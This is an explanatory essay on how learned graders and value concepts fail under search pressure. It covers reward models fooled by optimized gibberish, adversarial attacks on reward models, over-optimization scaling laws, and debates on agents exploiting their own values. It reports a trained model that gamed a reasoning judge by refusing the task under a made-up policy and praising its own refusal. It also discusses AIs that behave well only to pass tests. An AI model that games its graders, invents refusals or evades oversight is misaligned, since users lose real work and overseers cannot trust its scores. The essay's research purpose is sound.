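| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

*Pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, from Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis.*

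The generator trained without labels should have sampled correctly at a scale of 1. The classifier gave its finished pictures a confidence of around 50% in the intended class, but the researchers didn't see that class in them. At a larger scale, confidence rose to nearly 100%, and pictures that were supposed to show corgis looked much more like corgis. More search pressure therefore brought the classifier's judgments closer to people's, the opposite of what happened with AlexNet, probably because the diffusion model kept the search among plausible pictures, where the classifier's scores were mostly reliable.

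The generator trained with labels already samples from p(x | y), so a guidance scale of 1 brings its total scale to about 2 and a scale of 10 brings it to about 11. Between those two settings, recall fell from 0.52 to 0.32 and FID doubled. In a separate test on smaller pictures, raising the scale above 1 steadily reduced variety and increased precision, and FID was best at an intermediate scale. *GeoGuide* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with recall highest without guidance and slowly falling as guidance gets stronger.

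Variety clearly fell, but these figures don't show that the pictures became less realistic, since precision was still rising at a scale of 10. This is limited evidence of realism, though, because precision relies on another network's features to determine what counts as within the range of real photographs. The Inception Score also rose, from 187 to 284, but it had overrated the pictures that Santurkar and colleagues made with a classifier alone. Precision eventually stopped improving, and on the smaller pictures an older generator could reach levels that no amount of guidance could.

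A guidance scale of 10 is also far from pure maximization. In the example with the strange pattern, it would reveal almost nothing about what the classifier scores highest. Developers who found that a grader behaved well under moderate guidance would still know little about how it behaves under a much stronger search.

### From pictures to plans

One of Grace's defenders suggested that future AIs might plan the way diffusion models draw. A model would start with a random sequence of actions and predicted events and gradually clean it up into a realistic plan, while a learned grader steered it towards good outcomes. The defender reported that the more influence the grader has in such planners, the higher the plans score and the less realistic they become. The formula predicts this, but the defender offered no measurements.

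On this account, too much guidance should mostly be harmless, because the planning equivalent of a grotesque face is an unrealistic plan, which fails. The dangerous case is like getting a realistic picture of a corpse after asking for a happy person. It happens when the grader can't tell good realistic plans from bad ones. The defender's remedy was to keep improving the grader along with the planner.

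The distinction is useful because p(x) measures only how plausible a plan is, and many plausible plans are terrible. The fact that unrealistic plans fail is less reassuring, because a bridge built from such a plan might collapse with people on it.

A planner that stays close to its data may also be unable to do what people want from it. Jenner and Treutlein argue that the face generators show only that AI can produce samples from an existing distribution. There are no human examples of performance beyond the human level to sample from. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever a learned judge scores highest, but current judges become unreliable under such a search.

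Grace's defender answered that the planner needn't learn only from human plans. It could simulate the results of its own plans in a learned model of the world and train on those, finding plans that nobody had thought of. This would work around the limit, but it would change what p(x) means. At first, a high p(x) marks plans like those people have made and judged. After the planner has trained on its own simulations for many rounds, a high p(x) marks plans like its own earlier ones, which people's judgments may no longer cover. The grader then needs correct labels for the new plans, just as adversarial training needs them for altered pictures.

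Another participant proposed an experiment to test how far guidance can go beyond the data: train a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then use a classifier to guide it towards faces. The participant predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, and that the results would look nightmarish. Nobody in the discussion reported running the experiment. Ordinary guidance steers a generator towards something common in its training data, whereas this test would steer it towards images to which it assigns very low probability. A plan far better than any in the data would also have very low probability under a generator trained on plans.

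Suppose the one-in-a-billion input in the earlier example is a brilliant plan instead of a meaningless pattern. If it also scores 1.0, it gets the same weight as the pattern at every scale, because p(x) measures only how common an input is, not why it is rare. A scale low enough to keep out plans that fool the grader therefore also keeps out equally rare plans that are actually better. The KL penalty in language-model training, which keeps a model's answers close to those it would have given before that training, involves a similar tradeoff.

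A developer can get somewhat better plans without leaving the data. If the developer samples 1,000 humanlike plans and the grader reliably picks the best, the result will usually be about as good as the best plan in 1,000, which would be enough for many purposes. To get plans much better than any in the data, the developer has to search where p(x) is low, and the outcome then depends on whether the grader is still accurate on plans unlike any it has learned from.

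## Reward models that prefer gibberish

Reward models are the closest thing in use today to a learned value concept under search. They learn from people's preferences to score answers to questions, and developers use the scores to train language models, which is in effect a search for high-scoring answers.

### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model is typically a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, each with a record of which answer a person preferred. As Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) set out in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the usual loss for a pair is

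loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the question, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers y₁. A gap of 2 points means 88%. As with a classifier's scores, only the gap matters. The loss also puts no direct constraint on the scores of texts unlike any in the pairs.

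In the second stage, the language model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the language model in training, π₀ is the same model before this stage of training, and E[r] is the average score of π's answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over π's answers y. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π concentrates on answers that π₀ would rarely give. The number β sets how much is subtracted from the average score for each unit of divergence.

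Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, is short. Solving the formula for r and putting the result into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

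A smaller β therefore means more search pressure, and 1/β has the same role as the guidance scale in image generators. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1 point. At β = 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. At β = 0, all the probability goes to whatever text scores highest. Korbak and colleagues point out that nobody would want this even with a perfect reward model, because the language model would lose all its variety.

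### Gibberish above good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for texts that people would recognize as gibberish but a reward model would score highly. They trained an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores. A fixed scrambling step turned the attacker's fluent output into nonsense before scoring, so the search started outside natural language. They set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the attacker's starting point, to 0.

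The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The second target was a model from the same series, built on Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of scrambling, with eight answers to each of 100 questions, and compared the scores with those for GPT-5's answers. They also scored random strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work with.

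| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Scored above GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Scored above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimized gibberish, scrambling A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, scrambling B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

*Scores from two reward models, from Zhang and colleagues. The percentages compare each text with GPT-5's answer to the same question.*

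One question asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's answer, repeated programming terms mixed with scraps of several languages, scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Across all the questions, scrambling B beat GPT-5 by an average of 26.3 points. If score gaps are log-odds of human preference, as in the usual training loss, the reward model predicted odds of about 260 billion to 1 that people would prefer the gibberish.

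The random tokens are the most informative control. None of them scored above GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model, so strangeness alone does not earn a high score. Gibberish from scrambling B scored even lower before the attacker had trained, averaging −18.15. The reward model gives nearly all gibberish low scores, as people would, so a developer who tested it on random strings would have found nothing wrong. High-scoring gibberish is so rare that finding it takes a deliberate search. Similarly, AlexNet seemed to resist static images until the search ran for longer.

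The score can also depend on almost the whole text. Zhang and colleagues truncated answers from scrambling A and scored them with the Llama-based model. The first 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7, well below GPT-5's score, but the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than +30. The high score therefore doesn't come from a few words that a filter could remove. The truncated answers probably scored lower because the attacker was trained only on scores for complete answers.

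The study did not include the same search on readable text. GPT-5 wrote its answers without optimizing them against the reward model, and such a search might find fluent answers that score 44 points or more. So gibberish can outscore good answers, but the highest-scoring text could still be readable.

### How small would β have to be?

The formula for the best model gives a rough idea of when a KL penalty would keep out such gibberish. A gap of 26.3 points multiplies the odds of the gibberish, relative to ordinary good answers, by e^(26.3/β). At β = 1, that is the same factor of 260 billion, but the gibberish starts out far less likely than 1 in 260 billion, so the penalty should keep it out.

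Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured a starting probability in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They searched for token strings that scored highly on a different reward model. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary chat model, or roughly 1 in 10⁵⁸². If the gibberish starts out that unlikely, it overtakes the ordinary answers when 26.3/β exceeds 1,340, which means β below about 0.0196.

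| β | Odds multiplied by | Final odds of gibberish against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹¹ | 1 to 10⁵⁷⁰ |
| 0.1 | 10¹¹⁴ | 1 to 10⁴⁶⁸ |
| 0.02 | 10⁵⁷¹ | 1 to 10¹¹ |
| 0.019 | 10⁶⁰¹ | 10¹⁹ to 1 |

The change is extremely sudden. Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.019 takes the gibberish from practically impossible to practically certain.

The threshold is only a rough guess. The string that Kwa and colleagues measured had 133 tokens, and the gibberish in the 2026 study was about 15 times as long. If each token were equally unlikely in both texts, β would have to fall below about 0.0013. But the threshold is higher than that because repetitive text is easier to predict, and because many different gibberish texts score highly and their probabilities add up. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

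The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training may never reach. A language model learns only from the answers it samples. A model that starts with fluent answers would practically never produce a text with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁸², so it couldn't learn that such texts score well, even at β = 0. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting outside natural language.

Bad answers that are merely uncommon are a greater danger to ordinary training than gibberish is. Suppose one kind of bad answer starts out at 1 in a million and scores 3 points above good ones. It takes over once β falls below about 0.22, more than ten times the threshold for the gibberish. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports something similar for process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning. Language models in that study trained on competition mathematics problems and earned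 nearly perfect rewards, above 0.9, while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. Stylistic shortcuts accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

### Training on readable bad answers

Bukharin and colleagues looked for bad answers that an ordinary language model can write. They trained an attacker to produce answers that scored higher than its usual answers on the target reward model but very low on a second reward model. They treated disagreement between the two reward models as a sign that an answer was both unusual and bad. The attacks worked on three leading reward models, two of them far larger than those in the gibberish study.

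| Target | Size | Attacks that fooled it, by human judgment | The same, when the attacker only raised the target's score | A weakness they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 100% | 20% | Repeating the question |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | 79% | 18% | No punctuation |

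*Four people judged 50 pairs per method. An attack succeeds when the reward model scores the attacker's answer higher but people prefer the other one. From Bukharin and colleagues.*

The fourth column shows that a strong search does not always find bad answers. Without the second reward model, training for three times as long as was useful mostly produced answers that people did not find worse. In a related test, such answers were often still good apart from quirks like too much formatting.

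Attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This is some evidence for using several reward models together, but it is limited because the search selected answers on which two reward models disagreed. The search would miss any bad answer that both score highly, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Disagreement was also informative only when it was large. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 on the attacker's answers and −0.05 on ordinary ones.

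To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, in each of which an ordinary good answer was preferred to an attack. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack stopped working. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was longer stable training.

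Adversarial training had lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by several points, but here the score on the original RewardBench rose from 83.29 to 83.99. The procedure took about three times as much compute as standard training, and adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

Robustness to one attack is weak evidence of robustness to others. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on their gibberish as future work, but nobody seems to have tried their search on a reward model repaired this way. Later work on repairs is encouraging but limited in the same way. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training. Language models trained with its reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another model preferred their answers.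 In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), a reward model became more robust after training on a small share of its own failures, though the paper explicitly doesn't claim robustness to everything. *HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model's last layer, without retraining, to reduce its response to features associated with known tricks. This method needs examples of the tricks, so it can't be relied on against undiscovered ones.

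### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers had measured the general problem, over-optimization, well before the gibberish study. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then searched for answers that the small models scored highly and tracked how the gold model scored them.

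The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For the simplest kind of search, which samples n answers and keeps the one that scores highest, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d · (a − b · d), with d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b · log d in place of b · d. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the score fell more slowly.

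The fall in quality is important because simple noise can't explain it. If a reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a search for high scores would partly select for lucky noise, so quality would rise less than the score, but it would still rise. A decline means that the errors get worse as the search moves away from the training data, which is concept divergence. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which is true of its training data but stops being true at some length.

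They also found little benefit from the KL penalty. It made training settle earlier, but at any distance from the starting model the gold score was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model, and that the earlier formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

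Kwa and colleagues found that whether a KL penalty can be enough depends on how often the reward model makes large errors on the starting model's answers. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A language model can then give answers with an error of about t with probability c/t, which raises its average score by about c. However large c is, the KL penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the score can rise without limit while the answers get no better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty does lead to better answers. The two reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they think independence probably fails in practice.

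More preference data makes a harder search worthwhile, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a question. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws is only slightly better than the best of M. To double the useful KL budget, a developer has to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

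Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while growth proportional to M explained 57.1%. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

### Judges that reason before they score

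The gibberish study attacked reward models with 8 billion parameters that output a score without written reasoning, and its search had no penalty. A larger judge that reasons before scoring might reject a page of programming terms. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested size, a penalty and reasoning in actual training runs, though they did not repeat the gibberish search. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then used these smaller judges to train language models.

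Training with judges that did not reason failed at every judge size. The language models reached almost the highest possible score from the judge they trained on, while the gold judge's scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties with the 14-billion-parameter judge, using weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but none prevented the collapse. These weights aren't comparable with β in the worked example, because the training method rescales the scores and applies the penalty token by token. A heavy enough penalty would always prevent the collapse by keeping the language model almost unchanged, but the model would then hardly improve.

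Judges that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores given by the gold judge kept rising until the end of training. An ordinary test of agreement with the gold judge would not have predicted such a difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the best reasoning judge had scored 89.3 and the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had scored 87.8.

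Liu and colleagues found that one of the language models had learned to cheat. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited a made-up policy against writing essays, marked the end of its answer and then added a note praising the refusal as correct. They inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used the same strategy. The gold judge had instructions to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate it, but after reasoning about the answer it gave a 9 and noted that there was no adversarial content. Rewording the instructions several times did not help.

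The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cheating model, which has only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower than the cheating model, but a second Llama-based model, trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% by using similar tricks. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, and this trick may not work on stronger judges.

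This result is more worrying for ordinary training than the gibberish is. The language model started from fluent answers and found the strategy by itself after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps of training that was standard except for the lack of a KL penalty. Reasoning did not stop the search from finding answers that people would reject at a glance.

This run also reveals a weakness in the method that Gao and colleagues introduced, which measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one. By that measure the run succeeded, because both judges gave the answers high scores, and the trick was found only when people read the answers. The small judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and probably picked up its blind spots too. Reasoning judges trained without that written reasoning led to the usual collapse in the gold score.

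## Does the inference carry over to agents that plan?

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, the training process searches for outputs that score highly. An agent that plans would do this search itself, using its own values to score its options. Nobody has run the image experiments on the values of such an agent. Whether it would fail in the same way depends partly on how it uses its values when it plans, and partly on how freely it can change the world to suit them.

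### Would an agent try to fool its own values?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent would look for plans that fool its own evaluation only if its designers had given it the wrong kind of goal. Turner and a co-author, Garrett Baker, warn against a design in which a planner proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the planner's only goal is a high score. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The planner then has no more reason to choose a plan that makes a million diamonds than one that causes the grader to wrongly estimate a million. A capable planner will therefore search for misleading plans as readily as for good ones.

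If the grader is a formula that the planner applies to imagined plans, the planner can find the formula's flaws by imagining enough plans, without tampering with any hardware. Turner objects to a trained AI that treats the grade as its goal, but not to grading an AI's behavior during training.

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about how highly she would rate his plans. While he is young, the results look the same. But if he cares about her ratings, as he gets smarter he notices that she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near a gym teacher she has a crush on. Eventually he might find a string of scribbles that would raise her rating to 10 million. If he cared about working hard instead, he would have no reason to write the scribbles, because writing them isn't hard work.

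In this design, a grader for planting flowers would be about as easy to exploit as a grader for human values. Turner takes this as a sign that the design causes the problem, not the complexity of the goal. Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't manage to train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the planner. Turner thinks accepting any plan that scores above a high threshold wouldn't help much, because many bad plans would probably pass too.

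The underlying problem is the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest-scoring option tends to have a score that is too high. As with reward models, a harder search still finds better plans if the errors are independent, normally distributed noise. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of three plans has an average true value of 0.6 and the best-scoring of a million has 3.4, about half their scores. The curse becomes a disaster only if some errors are far larger than the real differences between plans, as with the gibberish that outscored good answers. Turner expects errors like that in a search over an enormous space of plans, but not when someone chooses among three research projects while feeling grumpy about one of them.

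Turner cites people as evidence that agents can plan in another way. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the most enjoyable one uses an internal rating, but their aim is to have fun, not to produce a high rating. They would reject a plan whose only merit was that it tricked them into expecting fun. Likewise, an agent that cares about diamonds and knows that its judgment is fallible would expect few diamonds to come from thinking hard about a being that wants to manipulate it, so it would spend the time on better ways of making diamonds.

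Such an agent can still fool itself. One critic imagined the hardworking boy reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would cure his distractions, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, because an agent can overestimate a plan without searching for plans that it would overestimate. One motive can also lead an agent to misjudge what would serve another, as when somebody who wants a golden laptop comes up with an argument that buying it would stimulate the economy.

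### Diamonds and liemonds

Critics answered that any strong planner searches over options of some kind. In a common design for game-playing programs, one network suggests actions, a second predicts their results, and a third estimates how good those results are. The program looks ahead through many futures and takes the action with the highest estimate. This search tends to favor actions whose results the third network overrates, whether its designers call that network a grader or the agent's values. One critic could not think of any design that might exceed human performance without such a search.

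A defender of Turner's view replied that the rest of the agent uses the planner as a tool, for example to find a route to the bar or a strategy for getting promoted. The agent doesn't use it to find whatever would raise its own value estimate the most, so it doesn't get plans that exploit the estimate. This describes people reasonably well, but it is less reassuring about AI, because programs that just take the action with the highest estimate already exist and play some games better than any human.

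In the critic's main example, developers try to make an agent value diamonds, but the concept it learns also covers "liemonds", an imaginary fake that takes far fewer resources to make. With 100 units of resources, the agent could make 10 diamonds at 10 units each or 100 liemonds at 1 unit each. It makes liemonds because, by its own values, 100 is better than 10. The agent doesn't need to deceive itself to do this, and thinking carefully about its values wouldn't change its mind, because it isn't mistaken about what it wants.

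The defender doubted that the agent would ever find liemonds. In training it received rewards for diamonds, so it learned habits that lead to diamonds, such as studying how they form or asking a jeweler. Those habits don't lead to liemonds, and every success strengthens them. The critic replied that a capable agent generalizes. A person who wants to save lives might think of uploading dying people into a computer, even though they have never seen a life saved that way. That person would see uploading as a clever new way to do what they always wanted, but it would be a bizarre loophole by the standard of evolution, which produced the motive, because uploaded people have no genes.

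Good habits may make the agent unlikely to think of liemonds on any given day, but it only has to think of them once. If the idea comes up in one planning session in 1,000, the chance that it comes up at least once in 5,000 sessions is 99.3%. After that, the agent's values give it a reason to return to the idea. Further training could correct the concept first, but only if somebody can tell liemonds from diamonds and is still able to object.

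Another critic pointed out that Turner compares a flawed grader with a correctly instilled value, even though training could get the value wrong too. Turner replied that some errors in a value are harmless. If a person fanatical about pink diamonds and a person fanatical about white ones both became superintelligent, both would still make diamonds. The same would not hold for someone fanatical about liemonds.

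Turner's argument is convincing for errors that the agent would itself recognize if it looked more closely, because the agent has a motive to avoid them. The argument doesn't cover cases where the agent's concept itself includes the wrong things. A classifier fooled by an adversarial example could be a model for either case, because it has no standard beyond its own scores by which to count its answer as an error.

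### Alien concepts or alien senses?

In a 2026 essay, machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger cited adversarial inputs as a primary piece of evidence that AIs have "alien concepts". Even when AIs otherwise seem to grasp a concept well, they respond to features that people can't perceive or make sense of. Krueger concludes that people can't infer as much from an AI's good behavior as from a person's. For example, a human who passes the bar exam is more likely to have a lawyer's other skills than an AI that passes it.

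A commenter asked whether the problem might be in a model's perception rather than its concepts. If noise too faint for people to see makes a model mislabel a picture, the model may just process images differently from people. The commenter thought this would be easier to fix than a mismatch in concepts, and less likely to make very capable systems misbehave. Krueger called this a good point and knew of no research on the question in that form.

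An optical illusion shows the difference between a perceptual error and a faulty concept. Two equal lines can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Most people who see this have a good concept of length and will trust a ruler over their eyes. If someone measured the lines, accepted the measurements and still called one line longer, their concept of length would be at fault.

A similar test could work on a model that handles several kinds of input. Researchers would present the same scene to it in several forms, such as a photograph, a readable text and a set of measurements. They would search for scenes that the model confidently calls birds, or good outcomes, and people who had all the facts would judge those scenes. If a non-bird passes as a bird only in the photograph, and the model changes its answer when it also gets the text and measurements, the fault is in how it processes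 photographs. If the model calls the non-bird a bird in every form, with full and accurate information, its concept covers something that the human one doesn't. The search should accept only scenes that pass in all the forms at once, because text has weaknesses too, as the gibberish shows.

Existing experiments give only limited evidence about whether such errors come from perception or from the concepts themselves. People who confused cats with dogs at 63 milliseconds mostly answered correctly when they had more time, so their concepts were fine. Stevinson and colleagues gave a toy network direct evidence about each class, with no picture to misperceive, and attacks still worked because the network's internal features overlapped. Errors can therefore arise even when perception is not at fault. In an ordinary image classifier, there may be no clear boundary between perception and concepts,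 since each layer transforms the previous layer's output and training rewards any pattern that predicts the label.

For an agent that plans, the commenter is probably right that faulty senses are the lesser problem. An agent that wants real diamonds has a reason to check a suspicious stone with a second instrument. It also doesn't look at its imagined futures through a camera, so pixel patterns that fool the camera wouldn't obviously affect its plans. But its value concept still has to be applied to some internal description of each future, and the overlaps in the toy network suggest that this step can also go wrong, in a way that better cameras wouldn't fix.

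### Acting through physics

The attacker in an image experiment sets every pixel directly. An agent can change its inputs only through the consequences of its actions, so many of the inputs that its values would score highest may be impossible to produce or take too much effort.

Limited control may not stop an agent, because it can make large changes to what it does control. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, moving all 150,528 pixel values by one brightness step lowered the log-odds by 5.9. Moving only 1% of the values by one step lowers the log-odds by 0.059, but moving that 1% by 100 steps each lowers them by 5.9 again. A sticker on an object works roughly like this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI's 2023 report, mentions attacks on physical objects, including one that misled the image model CLIP using only written words.

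This report's best example is the board game Go, in which an attacker can influence the opponent's input only by making legal moves. In 2022, FAR AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo can look ahead before each move, and examining 2,048 positions makes it strongly superhuman. An early version of the attack won 99% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead, but failed once KataGo examined 32 positions. A later version still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions.

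So a system can have serious weaknesses that an opponent can reach without direct access to its inputs. The attacking program had a great advantage, though, because it could practice against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and its losses had no consequences. An agent looking for weaknesses in its own values or in its overseers would often get no such practice. But some attacks need little practice. After a few games of trial and error, a human player on the team adapted the strategy and frequently beat Leela Zero, another strong program.

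An agent may also have more to vary than an image attacker. The number of possible 224 by 224 pixel images has more than 362,000 digits. The number of plans with 1,000 steps and 100 options at each step has only about 2,000. But the number of texts an AI agent could write using a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 5 million digits. That count overstates the agent's freedom, since most of those texts would have much the same effect on the world or none. Turner similarly says that an AI choosing among a handful of actions will find little that fools its overseer, while one that can write three paragraphs of its choice will find a lot.

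Whether the inference carries over depends largely on what the grader scores. If it scores a written plan, the planner controls the grader's input almost as freely as an attacker controls an image's pixels. If it scores the future that the agent predicts, the plan affects the score only through the agent's model of the world. An error in that model can make an impossible future look easy to reach, but the plan will probably fail when the agent tries it. The worst outcomes come from futures that the agent values wrongly and can bring about.

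False maxima must also take few resources to make. If each liemond took 11 units to make instead of 1, the agent with 100 units could make only 9 of them, so it would make 10 diamonds and nobody would notice the flaw in its concept. New technology changes how many resources things take to make. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and Soares are especially interested in this effect and compare it to ice cream, which revealed oddities in human taste only after people could make it. Physical limits therefore protect against a weak agent's false maxima, but they protect less as agents become more capable.

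### Refusing instead of maximizing

So far, the agent has pursued whatever its value concept scores highest. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing even slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would produce a result roughly worthless to people. But developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power or resist correction. Its most important motives would then apply to its own actions, not to the state of the world in the distant future.

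A strange concept may be good enough to keep an AI safe. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it refuses to lie, the second may be safe too, as long as the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation needn't distrust Bob just because the two would disagree about what counts as honest in some far-fetched case.

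Refusing harmful actions seems to Carlsmith more like classifying unusual cat pictures than generating the most cat-like one. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. Even an AI that did search for the most "schmonest" action, guided by a slightly wrong concept of honesty, might only do something odd. A slightly wrong long-term goal can still lead an AI to seize power, because power is useful for almost any such goal, but taking over the world is not an obvious way to be schmonest.

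The difficulty is that one part of the AI may search for plans that another part has to judge. If people ask it to make as much money as possible without breaking the law, it searches for profitable plans and relies on its concept of lawbreaking to reject the illegal ones. Suppose 1% of the plans it considers are illegal, all of these are more profitable than any legal plan, and the concept misses one illegal plan in 1,000. Then about one plan in 100,000 is illegal but not rejected, so an AI that considers a million plans and picks the most profitable one left will probably break the law.

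The chance that the AI picks an illegal plan is then 9.5% if it considers 10,000 plans and almost 100% if it considers a million. Similarly, a large enough search for the best bird picture returned a non-bird. If illegal plans were no more profitable than legal ones, the AI would pick one about once in 100,000 choices, however many plans it considered.

Carlsmith recognizes this problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbor. An AI that is forbidden to lie finds another way to reach the same harmful end. Making the prohibition absolute isn't a good solution, because the AI might then become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith instead wants developers to limit which harmful options the AI has, and to keep its desire for power weak compared with its aversion to harmful methods and to the risk of failure. In the example,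 the AI would have fewer illegal plans available and less to gain from each.

A commenter on the essay expected trained-in prohibitions to be shallow. The commenter argued that people follow norms largely because they want to see themselves, and be seen, as good. An AI trained mainly to get results would instead use its intelligence to get them and treat the prohibitions as obstacles. On this view, good behavior from a weak AI is poor evidence of what it values, because an AI that wanted only reward would also behave well as long as it couldn't get around its controls.

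Yudkowsky and Soares raise the related objection that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could reduce this gap. They could let an AI become more capable only where it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before using it for anything important. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work and training it on the results, so that the unchecked work is the same kind of work it trains on. Neither measure would be enough if the AI were behaving well just to pass the tests.

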